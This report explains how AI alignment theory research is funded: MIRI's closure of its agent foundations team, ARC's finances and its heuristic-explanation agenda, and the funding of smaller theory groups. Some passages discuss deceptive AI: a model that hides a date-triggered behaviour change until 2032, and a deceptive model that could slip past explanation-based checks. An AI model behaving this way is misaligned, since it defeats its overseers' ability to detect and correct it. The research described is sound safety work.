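MIRI retreated from research over about three and a half years, beginning with its newer alignment programme rather than agent foundations. By its own account, MIRI put most of its effort from 2017 to 2020 into this newer programme, which relied heavily on engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. For the next two years MIRI searched for a better plan and supported both programmes on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

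In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, who had long run its daily operations, had replaced Soares as its head (MIRI, 2023). Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Technical research was no longer the top priority. The three leaders disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for it, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organisation. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths until wider awareness of AI opened some political ones.

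Bourgon explained the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI had become less hopeful about technical solutions and more hopeful about public communication. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and MIRI was surprised by how reasonably non-specialists responded. Bourgon had also attended a US Senate forum that opened with a request for each guest's probability of an AI doomsday.

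MIRI now ranked policy and communications ahead of research. Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, disagreed in a footnote to the same update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted that research to serve regulators, for instance by using MIRI's agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. That would have given the agent foundations team a role in the new strategy.

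Little in MIRI's public statements that winter and spring pointed to a closure. Bourgon promised in an update to continue the alignment programmes and enlarge the research team, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organisation as growing again. But discussion of a closure had already started inside MIRI, and Demski later wrote that the discussion took up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

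### The decision and the arguments about it

MIRI announced the closure in June. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, both had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time, and had moved on to other priorities. The team had therefore depended on the confidence of two people inside MIRI, as well as on MIRI's donors.

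MIRI's leaders considered keeping a connection with the team, either by giving it a new focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its payroll and accounts, so the project does not need its own charitable status. As a sponsored group, the team would have relied on donations made specifically for it, an arrangement MIRI already had with the group AI Impacts. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense" and gave no further reason.

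MIRI's stated objection to the research was that time was short. It did not say the research was wrong, and it praised the team's "stellar work" and cited no failed theorem or outside review. Still, the decision reflected a lower opinion of this research than of other alignment work. On LessWrong, the forum where MIRI also posted the announcement, a staff member wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular". The staff member also thought it was good that the research existed.

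More generally, Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people at their present level of intelligence should not be attempting to align smarter-than-human AI at all. They thought humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers were similarly pessimistic about agent foundations if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and by 2024 MIRI's leaders expected powerful AI within about that period. But the advisers had doubted that the theory would apply to such systems, whereas MIRI's leaders said developing it would take too long. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the advisers were right about the theory.

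One reader on LessWrong pointed to a tension in the new strategy. Pausing AI development is useful because it gives people more time to work, and MIRI believed that alignment needed far more progress, so the reader asked why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for people working on it. In reply, the staff member explained why MIRI would not pay for the research itself, but not why it refused to lend its charitable status to researchers who could raise their own money. The office work and legal responsibility that come with sponsorship may have been reason enough.

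Another reader drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI systems could help with it, but decided not to publish it after talking with the team. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise money, control its budget and set its own agenda, which seemed healthier than staying in one that did not believe in the work. A third argument for the split was that MIRI could now take more controversial political positions without harming the researchers, who might find donors that disliked MIRI's politics.

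These advantages depended on a new organisation forming. The reader with the unpublished letter was helping to set one up, but reported that the team had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda. The likely first step was an umbrella body for people working separately.

### MIRI could have paid for the team

MIRI (2024) reported that it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but cancelled it because it already had more money than it usually did when it held fundraisers. MIRI had been drawing on large gifts it received in 2020 and 2021. It had also spent less than expected in 2024, and the stocks and bonds in which it held most of its reserves had performed well.

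The table shows MIRI's spending before and after the closure, with the 2025 and 2026 figures from MIRI (2025).

| Year | Spending | Reserves at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | not known |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | not known |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million (projected) |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (expected) | $10 million (expected, before new donations) |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle estimate) | not known |

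MIRI did not publish the team's cost, so this estimate is rough. A reader of Demski's appeal for funds took $10,000 a month to be a full salary for an alignment researcher. At that rate, five researchers would cost $600,000 a year before overheads, less than 4 percent of the $16 million. MIRI's spending rose by about $1.5 million in the year after the researchers left, so the closure was not part of a general cut.

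Money may still have influenced the decision. MIRI aims to hold at least two years' spending in reserve, and earlier in 2024 it had expected to fall below that level by the end of the year. It also did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would pay for communications and policy. This gave MIRI's leaders a reason to save the reserves for the work they believed in most, though they were choosing between uses of money they already had.

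MIRI could make this choice because most of its earlier donors had given general support, which left its leaders, rather than the donors, to decide whether theory deserved funding. MIRI could still use this money when its plans changed, but no team was guaranteed a share. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant was specifically for agent foundations and could not have paid for a publicity campaign.

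### Demski and the problem of trust

MIRI said that Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, a well-known account of the problems in the field. It is not clear who has paid for Garrabrant's work since, and his name is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists for 2024 or 2025.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had applied for grants and jobs, so far without success, and had opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He didn't expect it to become his main income. Readers encouraged him to ask for more, and one pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to make a salary. Demski liked the idea of having many small patrons because he wouldn't have to keep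 justifying his research in grant applications.

People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same research. His main question is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve a desirable property, such as safety. Researchers call this "tiling", because each version of the agent passes the property on to the next, like a repeated tile. The agent cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it must trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People deciding whether to trust an advanced AI system face the same difficulty. MIRI's earlier paper on HOL dealt with a special case of this problem, for programs that check proofs.

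Demski also wanted to work more openly. MIRI had kept some of his research secret, and he thought the secrecy had slowed it by cutting off criticism. He had also found it hard to see how secret work would affect the world even if it succeeded.

By January 2026 Abram Demski was much better funded. He reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that he had obtained grants and donations in 2025 to cover 2025 and 2026, though he did not name the funders. He was seeking money for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors can choose projects to support. The profile *Abram Demski* on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network.

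Since leaving MIRI, Demski has written two papers on trust for ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment. The first, *Understanding Trust*, treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are known and certain. The second, *Communication & Trust*, gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For example, a robot that steps into a puddle might damage its processor without choosing to modify itself. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement. Two of the four people he mentored in early 2025 became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*.

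### Eisenstat and the theory of concepts

Sam Eisenstat, another of MIRI's theorists, received larger and better documented support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $103,000 for Eisenstat's research, nearly twice the $54,000 it lists for MIRI itself. According to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), it would have given Eisenstat another $70,000 with $5 million more to distribute, and another $130,000 with $10 million more. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a much larger grant for Eisenstat the next year, $593,000.

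MIRI was to receive half of that $593,000 on behalf of Eisenstat's programme, and the other half was to go through Ashgro, a charity that acts as fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. MIRI had decided not to sponsor the team as a group, but it was willing to handle restricted money for at least one theorist.

Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, published in 2025, is about how to organise information so that each question needs only a small part of it. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together instead of sorting it into separate parts.

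If ten thermometers are in one room, a compressed file of their readings may be very small, but a reader might have to unpack all of it to find one number. A condensed record would have one note for the room's temperature and a short note for each thermometer's error. A reader would need only two notes to recover the third thermometer's reading. The shared note acts as a concept, since "room temperature" is not itself one of the readings but helps explain all of them.

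This matters for alignment if different learners would arrive at roughly the same notes, because people could then hope to find their own concepts inside an AI system and refer to them reliably. *Research directions in condensation* sets out a programme for finding conditions strict enough to make the set of notes approximately unique, but loose enough to hold in interesting cases. Demski says in his review, *Condensation* (2025), that John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions has similar goals and methods. In his January update, Demski says Eisenstat's theory gives him most of his hope that researchers may soon be able to define ideas such as agency and alignment precisely.

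### AFFINE

AFFINE was meant to give the former team an institutional home, but it has had little money for that purpose. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $165,000 for its technical research and $79,000 for a separate project on algorithm design. Together these would pay about two researchers for a year at $10,000 a month each, and they made up 0.7 percent of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in that round. Soares and Bourgon were among the six people who advised the fund in its main track, which recommended $43,000 of the money for AFFINE and $251,000 of the money for Eisenstat. The published totals do not show each adviser's opinion separately.

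By 2026 AFFINE was also training new people through a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic. It had thirty participants, and the mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. AFFINE told participants that it did not want empirical work, or anything they could make significant progress on in a month. The organisers believe that researchers have not yet found the right way to state the alignment problem, and that funders' preference for quick results that are easy to assess pushes newcomers towards easier questions. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. That shows they enjoyed it and found it useful, but a funder would still have almost no evidence for judging its value as research.

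The organisers have since planned a second seminar for January 2027 and hope to add a longer fellowship. AFFINE applied on Manifund for enough money to pay its core team of three the minimum wage for two months while they prepared.

AI progress has meanwhile complicated MIRI's main reason for the closure, because faster progress leaves less time for theory but also gives theorists better tools. AFFINE's organisers report that current models are very good at well-specified problems in technical mathematics, and Demski told them that a recent version of Claude had passed a tipping point in its usefulness to him. The unpublished letter expressed hope for something close to this in 2024. The organisers still expect people to be the bottleneck, because models are weaker at finding the right question and people have trouble evaluating work they could not do themselves. If they are right, losing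 its few experienced theorists would leave the field less able to benefit from the new tools.

### Who pays MIRI now

In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years to support its new work, with a target of $6 million. Meeting the target would have raised its reserves from $10 million to $16 million, enough for two years of planned spending. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million, with $1.8 million coming from about 350 donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in matching money. New donors gave 38 percent of the $1.8 million.

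MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the matching money is counted. Donors themselves gave $1.8 million, 28 percent less than the $2.5 million that 358 people gave to MIRI's December 2017 appeal. Without Vitalik Buterin's gift, the 2017 appeal raised about $1.7 million, so MIRI's ordinary supporters gave about as much for public warnings as they had for research, before adjusting for inflation. MIRI also noted that cryptocurrency prices had been falling, which may have reduced gifts from cryptocurrency holders, who had been generous in earlier booms.

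Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI attributes the second gift to Moskovitz himself rather than to Coefficient Giving. MIRI said the fundraiser and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided 89 percent of the $16.3 million raised, and Moskovitz alone provided 61 percent.

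Before those gifts arrived, MIRI had planned to spend about $3.2 million in 2026 on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. Its communications staff of about seven had spent much of 2025 promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller but cost MIRI more than it earned. Most of the research budget goes to governance, including a draft international agreement to halt superintelligence development. MIRI still pays for what it calls "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research.

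## Who pays for the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments?

ARC raised about $20.2 million from its founding in 2021 to the end of 2024, almost all of it in gifts. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million, or 7.5 percent. Most other donors are not publicly named. Much of the money paid for a team that tested AI models and later split off as METR. Since then, the UK's Alignment Project is the only funder ARC is known to have named for its theoretical work.

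### The first donors

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in general support in March 2022 and another $1.25 million that November, the latter meant to last two years. The text of the November grant, reproduced on Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* page, describes ARC's work in one sentence and doesn't assess it. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI, which was less than half the size of the November grant, after a panel of expert reviews.

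Open Philanthropy had other ways of knowing what ARC was doing. Christiano had advised it on MIRI in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, was ARC's secretary and treasurer in 2022, according to the copy of ARC's tax filing on the website Intellispect. Daniel Dewey, who had studied MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, was on ARC's board. A funder this close to a recipient can judge its work without commissioning reviews, but outsiders cannot check that judgement, and the overlapping roles are a potential conflict of interest.

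In November 2025 Open Philanthropy still listed only these two grants to ARC. The second would have run out around the end of 2024, and it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy declined to renew it or ARC never asked. Jaan Tallinn has given more, about $2.2 million.

ARC also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that it now thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not it did legally. It set the full sum aside. ARC called this an easy decision, because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In 2024 it announced that it had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

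ARC's 2022 filing is consistent with this. It lists $1.25 million under "other liabilities", and ARC did not count the FTX grant as revenue, since its revenue minus its spending exactly matches the growth in its net assets. Open Philanthropy's November grant was also for $1.25 million, but neither organisation described it as a replacement. ARC's income more than doubled the next year, so losing FTX's funding did it no visible financial harm.

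### What the tax filings show

The table uses figures from ARC's tax filings, as copied by the websites Intellispect, Grantable and Cause IQ (on its *Alignment Research Center* page). The net assets for 2022 come directly from the filing, and those for the other years are running totals of revenue minus spending.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets at year end | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
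| 2021 | $0.48 million | $0.15 million | $0.32 million | about $0.32 million |
| 2022 | $4.47 million | $1.43 million | $4.72 million | $3.36 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $6.27 million | $7.41 million | about $7.13 million |
| 2024 | $5.22 million | $9.05 million | $3.69 million | about $3.30 million |

The difference between ARC's total and net assets shows that it owed less than $300,000 at the end of 2023, too little to include the FTX money. ARC had probably paid that money back, or at least stopped counting it as a debt, before the 2024 announcement.

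Most of ARC's growth in 2022 and 2023 was in testing AI models rather than in theory. ARC had eight employees in 2022 and hired six people that year for its new evaluations project. In 2023 it reported 28 employees. The theory programme hired two people that year and hosted five visiting researchers, while the evaluators tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

ARC's theoretical work was cheap partly because Christiano, according to the 2022 filing, worked 60 hours a week without pay. ARC also gave $257,000 to individuals that year, almost a fifth of its spending. This was probably mostly prize money for a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model's answers to match the information it has learned, even when a false answer would look better.

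Cause IQ lists three institutional donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $1,846,000 for ARC's evaluation team. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that housed several grantmaking projects, gave $1.5 million for general purposes and may have been passing on other people's money. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, paid Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million grant. Together with Tallinn's gifts and Open Philanthropy's first grant, these come to about $7.1 million, a little over a third of ARC's revenue from 2021 to 2024. One or two people may have given most of the other $13 million, in which case ARC would depend on them far more than on Open Philanthropy.

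### Theory and evaluation after the split

In 2024 ARC transferred $4,553,935 to METR. Kindora, a directory of grantmakers, lists the purpose as "program spin-off" and dates the transfer to 2025, but the other figures on its page match ARC's 2024 return. The transfer took almost two-thirds of ARC's net assets and accounts for its apparent loss of $3.8 million that year. Without it, ARC would have had a surplus of about $0.7 million.

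ProPublica's page for Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) shows revenue of $13.6 million for 2024. METR's surplus for the year equals its year-end net assets, so it began the year with no net assets, and its revenue almost certainly includes ARC's transfer.

| 2024 | ARC | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.2 million | $13.6 million |
| Revenue without the transfer | $5.2 million | about $9.1 million |
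| Spending without the transfer | $4.5 million | $8.2 million |
| Net assets at year end | about $3.3 million | $5.4 million |

METR therefore raised about 1.7 times as much new money as ARC, not the 2.6 times that the headline figures suggest. But the ARC column includes some evaluation work. METR's return shows that a related organisation paid six METR staff about $458,000 in total during the year. One of them, Kyle Scott, received $94,127, the same amount that ARC's return shows it paid him. The theorists' budget must therefore have been below $4.5 million. Jacob Hilton, who had become ARC's president, and the four staff with the title "researcher" earned $1.1 million between them.

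Donors probably preferred evaluation to theory. The Founders Pledge grant is the most direct evidence, because it was only for the evaluators. A donor who funds evaluation can also see within months whether a developer or government has used the results, while a donor who funds theory may wait years for anything comparable.

The totals are weaker evidence, because they depend on what each group could spend as well as on what donors wanted to fund. METR was hiring, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paused recruitment to its theory team in January 2024. A theory group of about five people that already covers its costs has little reason to ask for $9 million. ARC's founder, Christiano, was also withdrawing from daily work, and the 2024 return lists him as an unpaid board member working a quarter of an hour a week. METR was in its first year and may have received grants meant to last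 several years, which charities often have to record as income at once.

ARC's more recent funding is mostly unknown. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) thanked the UK's Alignment Project for funding ARC, but the amount is not public. The fund's grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page. Even a £1 million grant would have covered less than a third of ARC's 2024 spending, excluding the transfer, so other donors or ARC's reserves must be paying for the rest. At the end of 2024, ARC had enough reserves for about nine months at that year's rate of spending.

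Conventional science funders also contributed a little. Wilson Wu held a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and Michael Winer, another of the paper's lead authors, acknowledged a grant from the US Department of Energy.

### Christiano's return and ARC's plan

Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano said he would spend most of the next six months on ARC's research agenda, while still working one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC began recruiting a chief of staff, whose duties would include fundraising, and an "automation lead" to help language models take over more of ARC's technical work. It planned to hire more researchers within a few months. Christiano expected ARC to grow quickly but did not say who would pay for the growth.

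ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of what a powerful network does during training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better training objective. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its answers before then may be perfect, so ordinary training has nothing to penalise. A full explanation of why those answers were good would have to mention the model's check on the date, and developers could then penalise the model for behaviour it had never shown.

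The first of ARC's two bets is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. For example, simulated billiard balls may collect on one side of a table when a physicist expected them to spread evenly. With enough work, people have nearly always found the cause of such surprises. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this idea the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks it very likely holds for neural networks too, which he regards as more complex than other computations but not fundamentally different.

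The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Networks acquire far more complicated behaviour through gradient descent, a method that makes many small adjustments to reduce errors, and ARC hopes gradient descent can also find the explanations. Christiano thinks this bet is more likely to fail than succeed. The mathematical record may also make the bet look better than it is, since mathematicians tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving.

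### Competing with random sampling

Until 2025 ARC had no particular standard for judging whether an estimate was good enough. It now compares its methods with random sampling. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single output. ARC's "matching sampling principle" conjectures that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation of the network, can always do at least as well in about the time those N runs would take. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the network's list of parameters.

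ARC's first version had a loophole that let the "explanation" simply state the average output. The current version adds a second input, which acts as a randomly chosen question about the network. The estimator has to do well on average over all such questions, and a short explanation cannot list every answer.

ARC illustrates the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. By a simple argument, it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent, a difference that takes about 10,000 random samples to detect. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can describe. Alternatively, the output may depend on only the first ten bits, and the circuit may happen to return 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. A fair coin tossed 1,024 times often lands that far from half, so the 49 percent needs no explanation. The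 explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 cases, about a tenth as many runs as sampling needs.

Because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network is being trained, in about the same time as the training takes. This could double the cost of training. ARC considers that a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe, but a company in a close race with its competitors might not.

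The new standard should make ARC easier for donors to judge, because anyone with the code can measure whether a method beats sampling, even if they don't share Christiano's views about AI. But, as with MIRI's theorems, donors can't infer from a correct result whether the work will ever make an AI system safer.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

ARC's first success under this standard was estimating how likely a new random direction is to lie within 90 degrees of every direction in a given random set. ARC's algorithm takes the directions in the set one at a time and, after each, replaces the exact function with the closest simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. ARC extended the approach to estimating how often a random logical formula is true and to calculating the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to its determinant.

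The main result of 2026 is a method for estimating a random network's average output without running it, by applying cumulant propagation layer by layer. The hard part is handling the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. If the inputs to two units have covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is a sum of terms involving c, c², c³ and so on. In a random network 256 units wide, c is usually around 1/16, which makes c² about 1/256 and c³ about 1/4,096, so the algorithm can safely drop the later terms.

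This doesn't work when a unit is paired with itself. Then c is the unit's own variance, and neither it nor its powers shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues handle these cases separately. With that correction and one other, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order of relation the algorithm tracks. If K is 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. Without the two corrections, the error stays about the same at any width.

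Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm matches sampling's accuracy about n times faster. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by much less with four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order relations.

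The test most relevant to alignment was estimating the probabilities of rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000.

They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random networks. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, which must account for training, to be much harder.

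### A $150,000 contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to improve on its method for estimating the outputs of random networks within a fixed amount of computation. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes. Including the first phase, the prizes totaled $150,000. ARC's earlier prizes were for problems less central to its research or meant mainly for teaching. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score.

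Contestants could use any method, and ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling. In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* by AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest with ARC. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and ARC already knew that its own method broke down as networks got deeper. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. This is a sensible way to develop such methods, but even if one wins, deeper networks will remain a problem. Entries closed on 17 October.

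ARC may also learn less from the entries than their number suggests. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, and that almost none of those 864 had a published description. It argues that prizes for high scores give people a reason to keep their methods to themselves. According to AIcrowd, the second phase offered $80,000 for scores and $20,000 for the written idea that did most to advance ARC's research.

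### Objections from a former researcher

The most detailed public criticism of ARC's agenda comes from a theorist who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that it could succeed. He had volunteered, with ARC's support, to write public explanations of the plan, but he kept putting it off because he could not present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, whose thinking he never fully understood. If someone working on the agenda full time had this much trouble, a donor could hardly have evaluated it from the published papers.

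His main objection concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing in the network explains why the world is like that. Researchers using ARC's method therefore have to take some patterns as given. But then they might also take as given that "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and a deceptive model would pass. In 2025 ARC's researchers thought they might have to treat even some logical facts this way, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. One of them conceded that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem.

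Christiano replied after his return in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For instance, it should predict how much losing a queen hurts a chess-playing network's chances more accurately than it could by playing a comparable number of games. ARC can leave only facts about the outside data unexplained, and it should favour the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the preference for simple facts would rule it out as a starting point. The reply makes the agenda easier to test but also more ambitious, since ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling a difficult behaviour a brute fact.

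A second objection is that an explanation of limited size can cover only part of the network, and could describe harmless details while missing a hidden plan to deceive. ARC answers that the explanation can be as large as the network, perhaps a trillion parameters, and should cover all of the structure the network has learned. The estimator can handle the unstructured details by calculating for longer. Christiano accepts that ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to include, and hopes to learn them through the same kind of training used for the model.

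The critic also asked what happens if an AI system builds another AI system, or hires people, to do its work. An explanation of the first system may then depend on the second one honestly pursuing its assigned goal. Christiano agreed that ARC's method offers no guarantee here. An aligned system could still fail to align its successor, and ARC could at most offer the first system the same techniques it offers human researchers.

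ARC has postponed most work on facts about the outside world until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Christiano thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The former researcher said he was no longer close enough to the work to assess the new answers.

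## What happened to other theory groups as funders changed their priorities?

Perhaps a few dozen people do theoretical alignment research outside MIRI and ARC, many of them on grants that last a year or two. Since late 2022, one large funder has collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has raised its standard for grants, and Open Philanthropy has asked mainly for experiments on existing models. Published grants show no decline in total funding for these smaller groups, but a larger share now comes from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2025, SFF recommended about $3.7 million for ten such groups, with more than a third of that sum depending on other donors giving as well.

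### A census of theory in 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts theoretical work into nine agendas. Some are part of agent foundations or closely related to it, such as research on tiling and natural abstractions. Two concern corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Elliott Thornley, for example, proposes agents that have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, so they would not give up anything to change the timing. Researchers working on "high-actuation spaces" think future AI may not run on anything like today's networks, so they want to describe a system's goals without relying on what the system is made of.

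The last column of the table adds funding that the review leaves out.

| Agenda | Some of the people | Full-time staff (estimate) | Funders in the review | Other known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Alex Altair | no estimate | none | SFF (Eisenstat, AFFINE) |
| Tiling agents | Abram Demski | 1–10 | none | SFF (James Payor, AFFINE) |
| High-actuation spaces | Sahil K, Matt Farr, Topos Institute | 1–10 | none | SFF (Topos Institute, Live Theory) |
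| Asymptotic guarantees | Jacob Pfau, Geoffrey Irving | 5–10 | AI Security Institute | |
| Heuristic explanations | Jacob Hilton, Eric Neyman | 1–10 | none | SFF, the Alignment Project (both to ARC) |
| Behaviour alignment theory (corrigibility) | Elliott Thornley, Michael Cohen, John Wentworth | 1–10 | none | SFF (Wentworth, David Lorell) |
| Other corrigibility | Jeremy Gillen | 1–10 | none | |
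| Natural abstractions | John Wentworth, David Lorell, Sam Eisenstat | 1–10 | none | SFF (all three) |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy, Gergely Szücs | 3 | SFF, ARIA, AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving | |

The reviewers name a funder for only two of the nine agendas. They list the British government's AI Security Institute twice, and Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder) once each. Most of the blanks are gaps in the review, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to people working on seven of the nine agendas. The list therefore doesn't show that the British government is the main funder of alignment theory. The reviewers found funders for all six of their agendas on systems of many AIs. Theory may be harder to trace because much of its money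 goes to individuals, who seldom list their donors publicly.

The staff estimates are just as loose. There is no estimate for agent foundations, and those for the other eight add up to between 14 and 73 full-time people, probably with some people counted twice. For comparison, the reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on the industry's usual kind of alignment, which is adjusting a model's outputs through further training.

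Coefficient Giving paid for the review. The reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, they covered the year to 30 November 2025 and did not collect funding amounts. They acknowledge that they mostly capture work that is ready to be written up as a paper. The review therefore probably misses more theoretical than experimental work, because a theorist can work for a year before having anything to publish.

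### The FTX collapse and the Long-Term Future Fund

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charity's grant programme, the Future Fund, also ended. ARC had other donors, but researchers living on stipends did not. The obvious place for them to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which typically answered applicants within a month.

Applications to the fund rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on its previous sixteen months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). At the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar for grants because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Under the new bar, it would have turned down 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year.

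Even after raising its bar, the fund soon lacked the money for every grant that cleared it. By July 2023 it had $992,871 left, about one month's spending, and had put roughly the weakest 40 percent of those grants on hold. If applications were as good as those of early 2022, the higher bar and the hold together meant that only about 43 percent of the projects the fund would once have supported could go ahead without delay.

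These figures cover every kind of grant, including a forecasting website and a podcast, so they don't isolate the effect on theory. FTX was also not the only cause. Applications had more than doubled, so the fund would have had to become more selective even on a steady income. The worst losses may also be missing from the data, since a theorist who lost a stipend in 2023 and went into industry would not appear in a 2025 census.

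The Long-Term Future Fund also depended partly on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 percent of its funding in 2022 and employed its chair, Asya Bergal. The fund wanted more independence, and Open Philanthropy agreed to help by giving two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.
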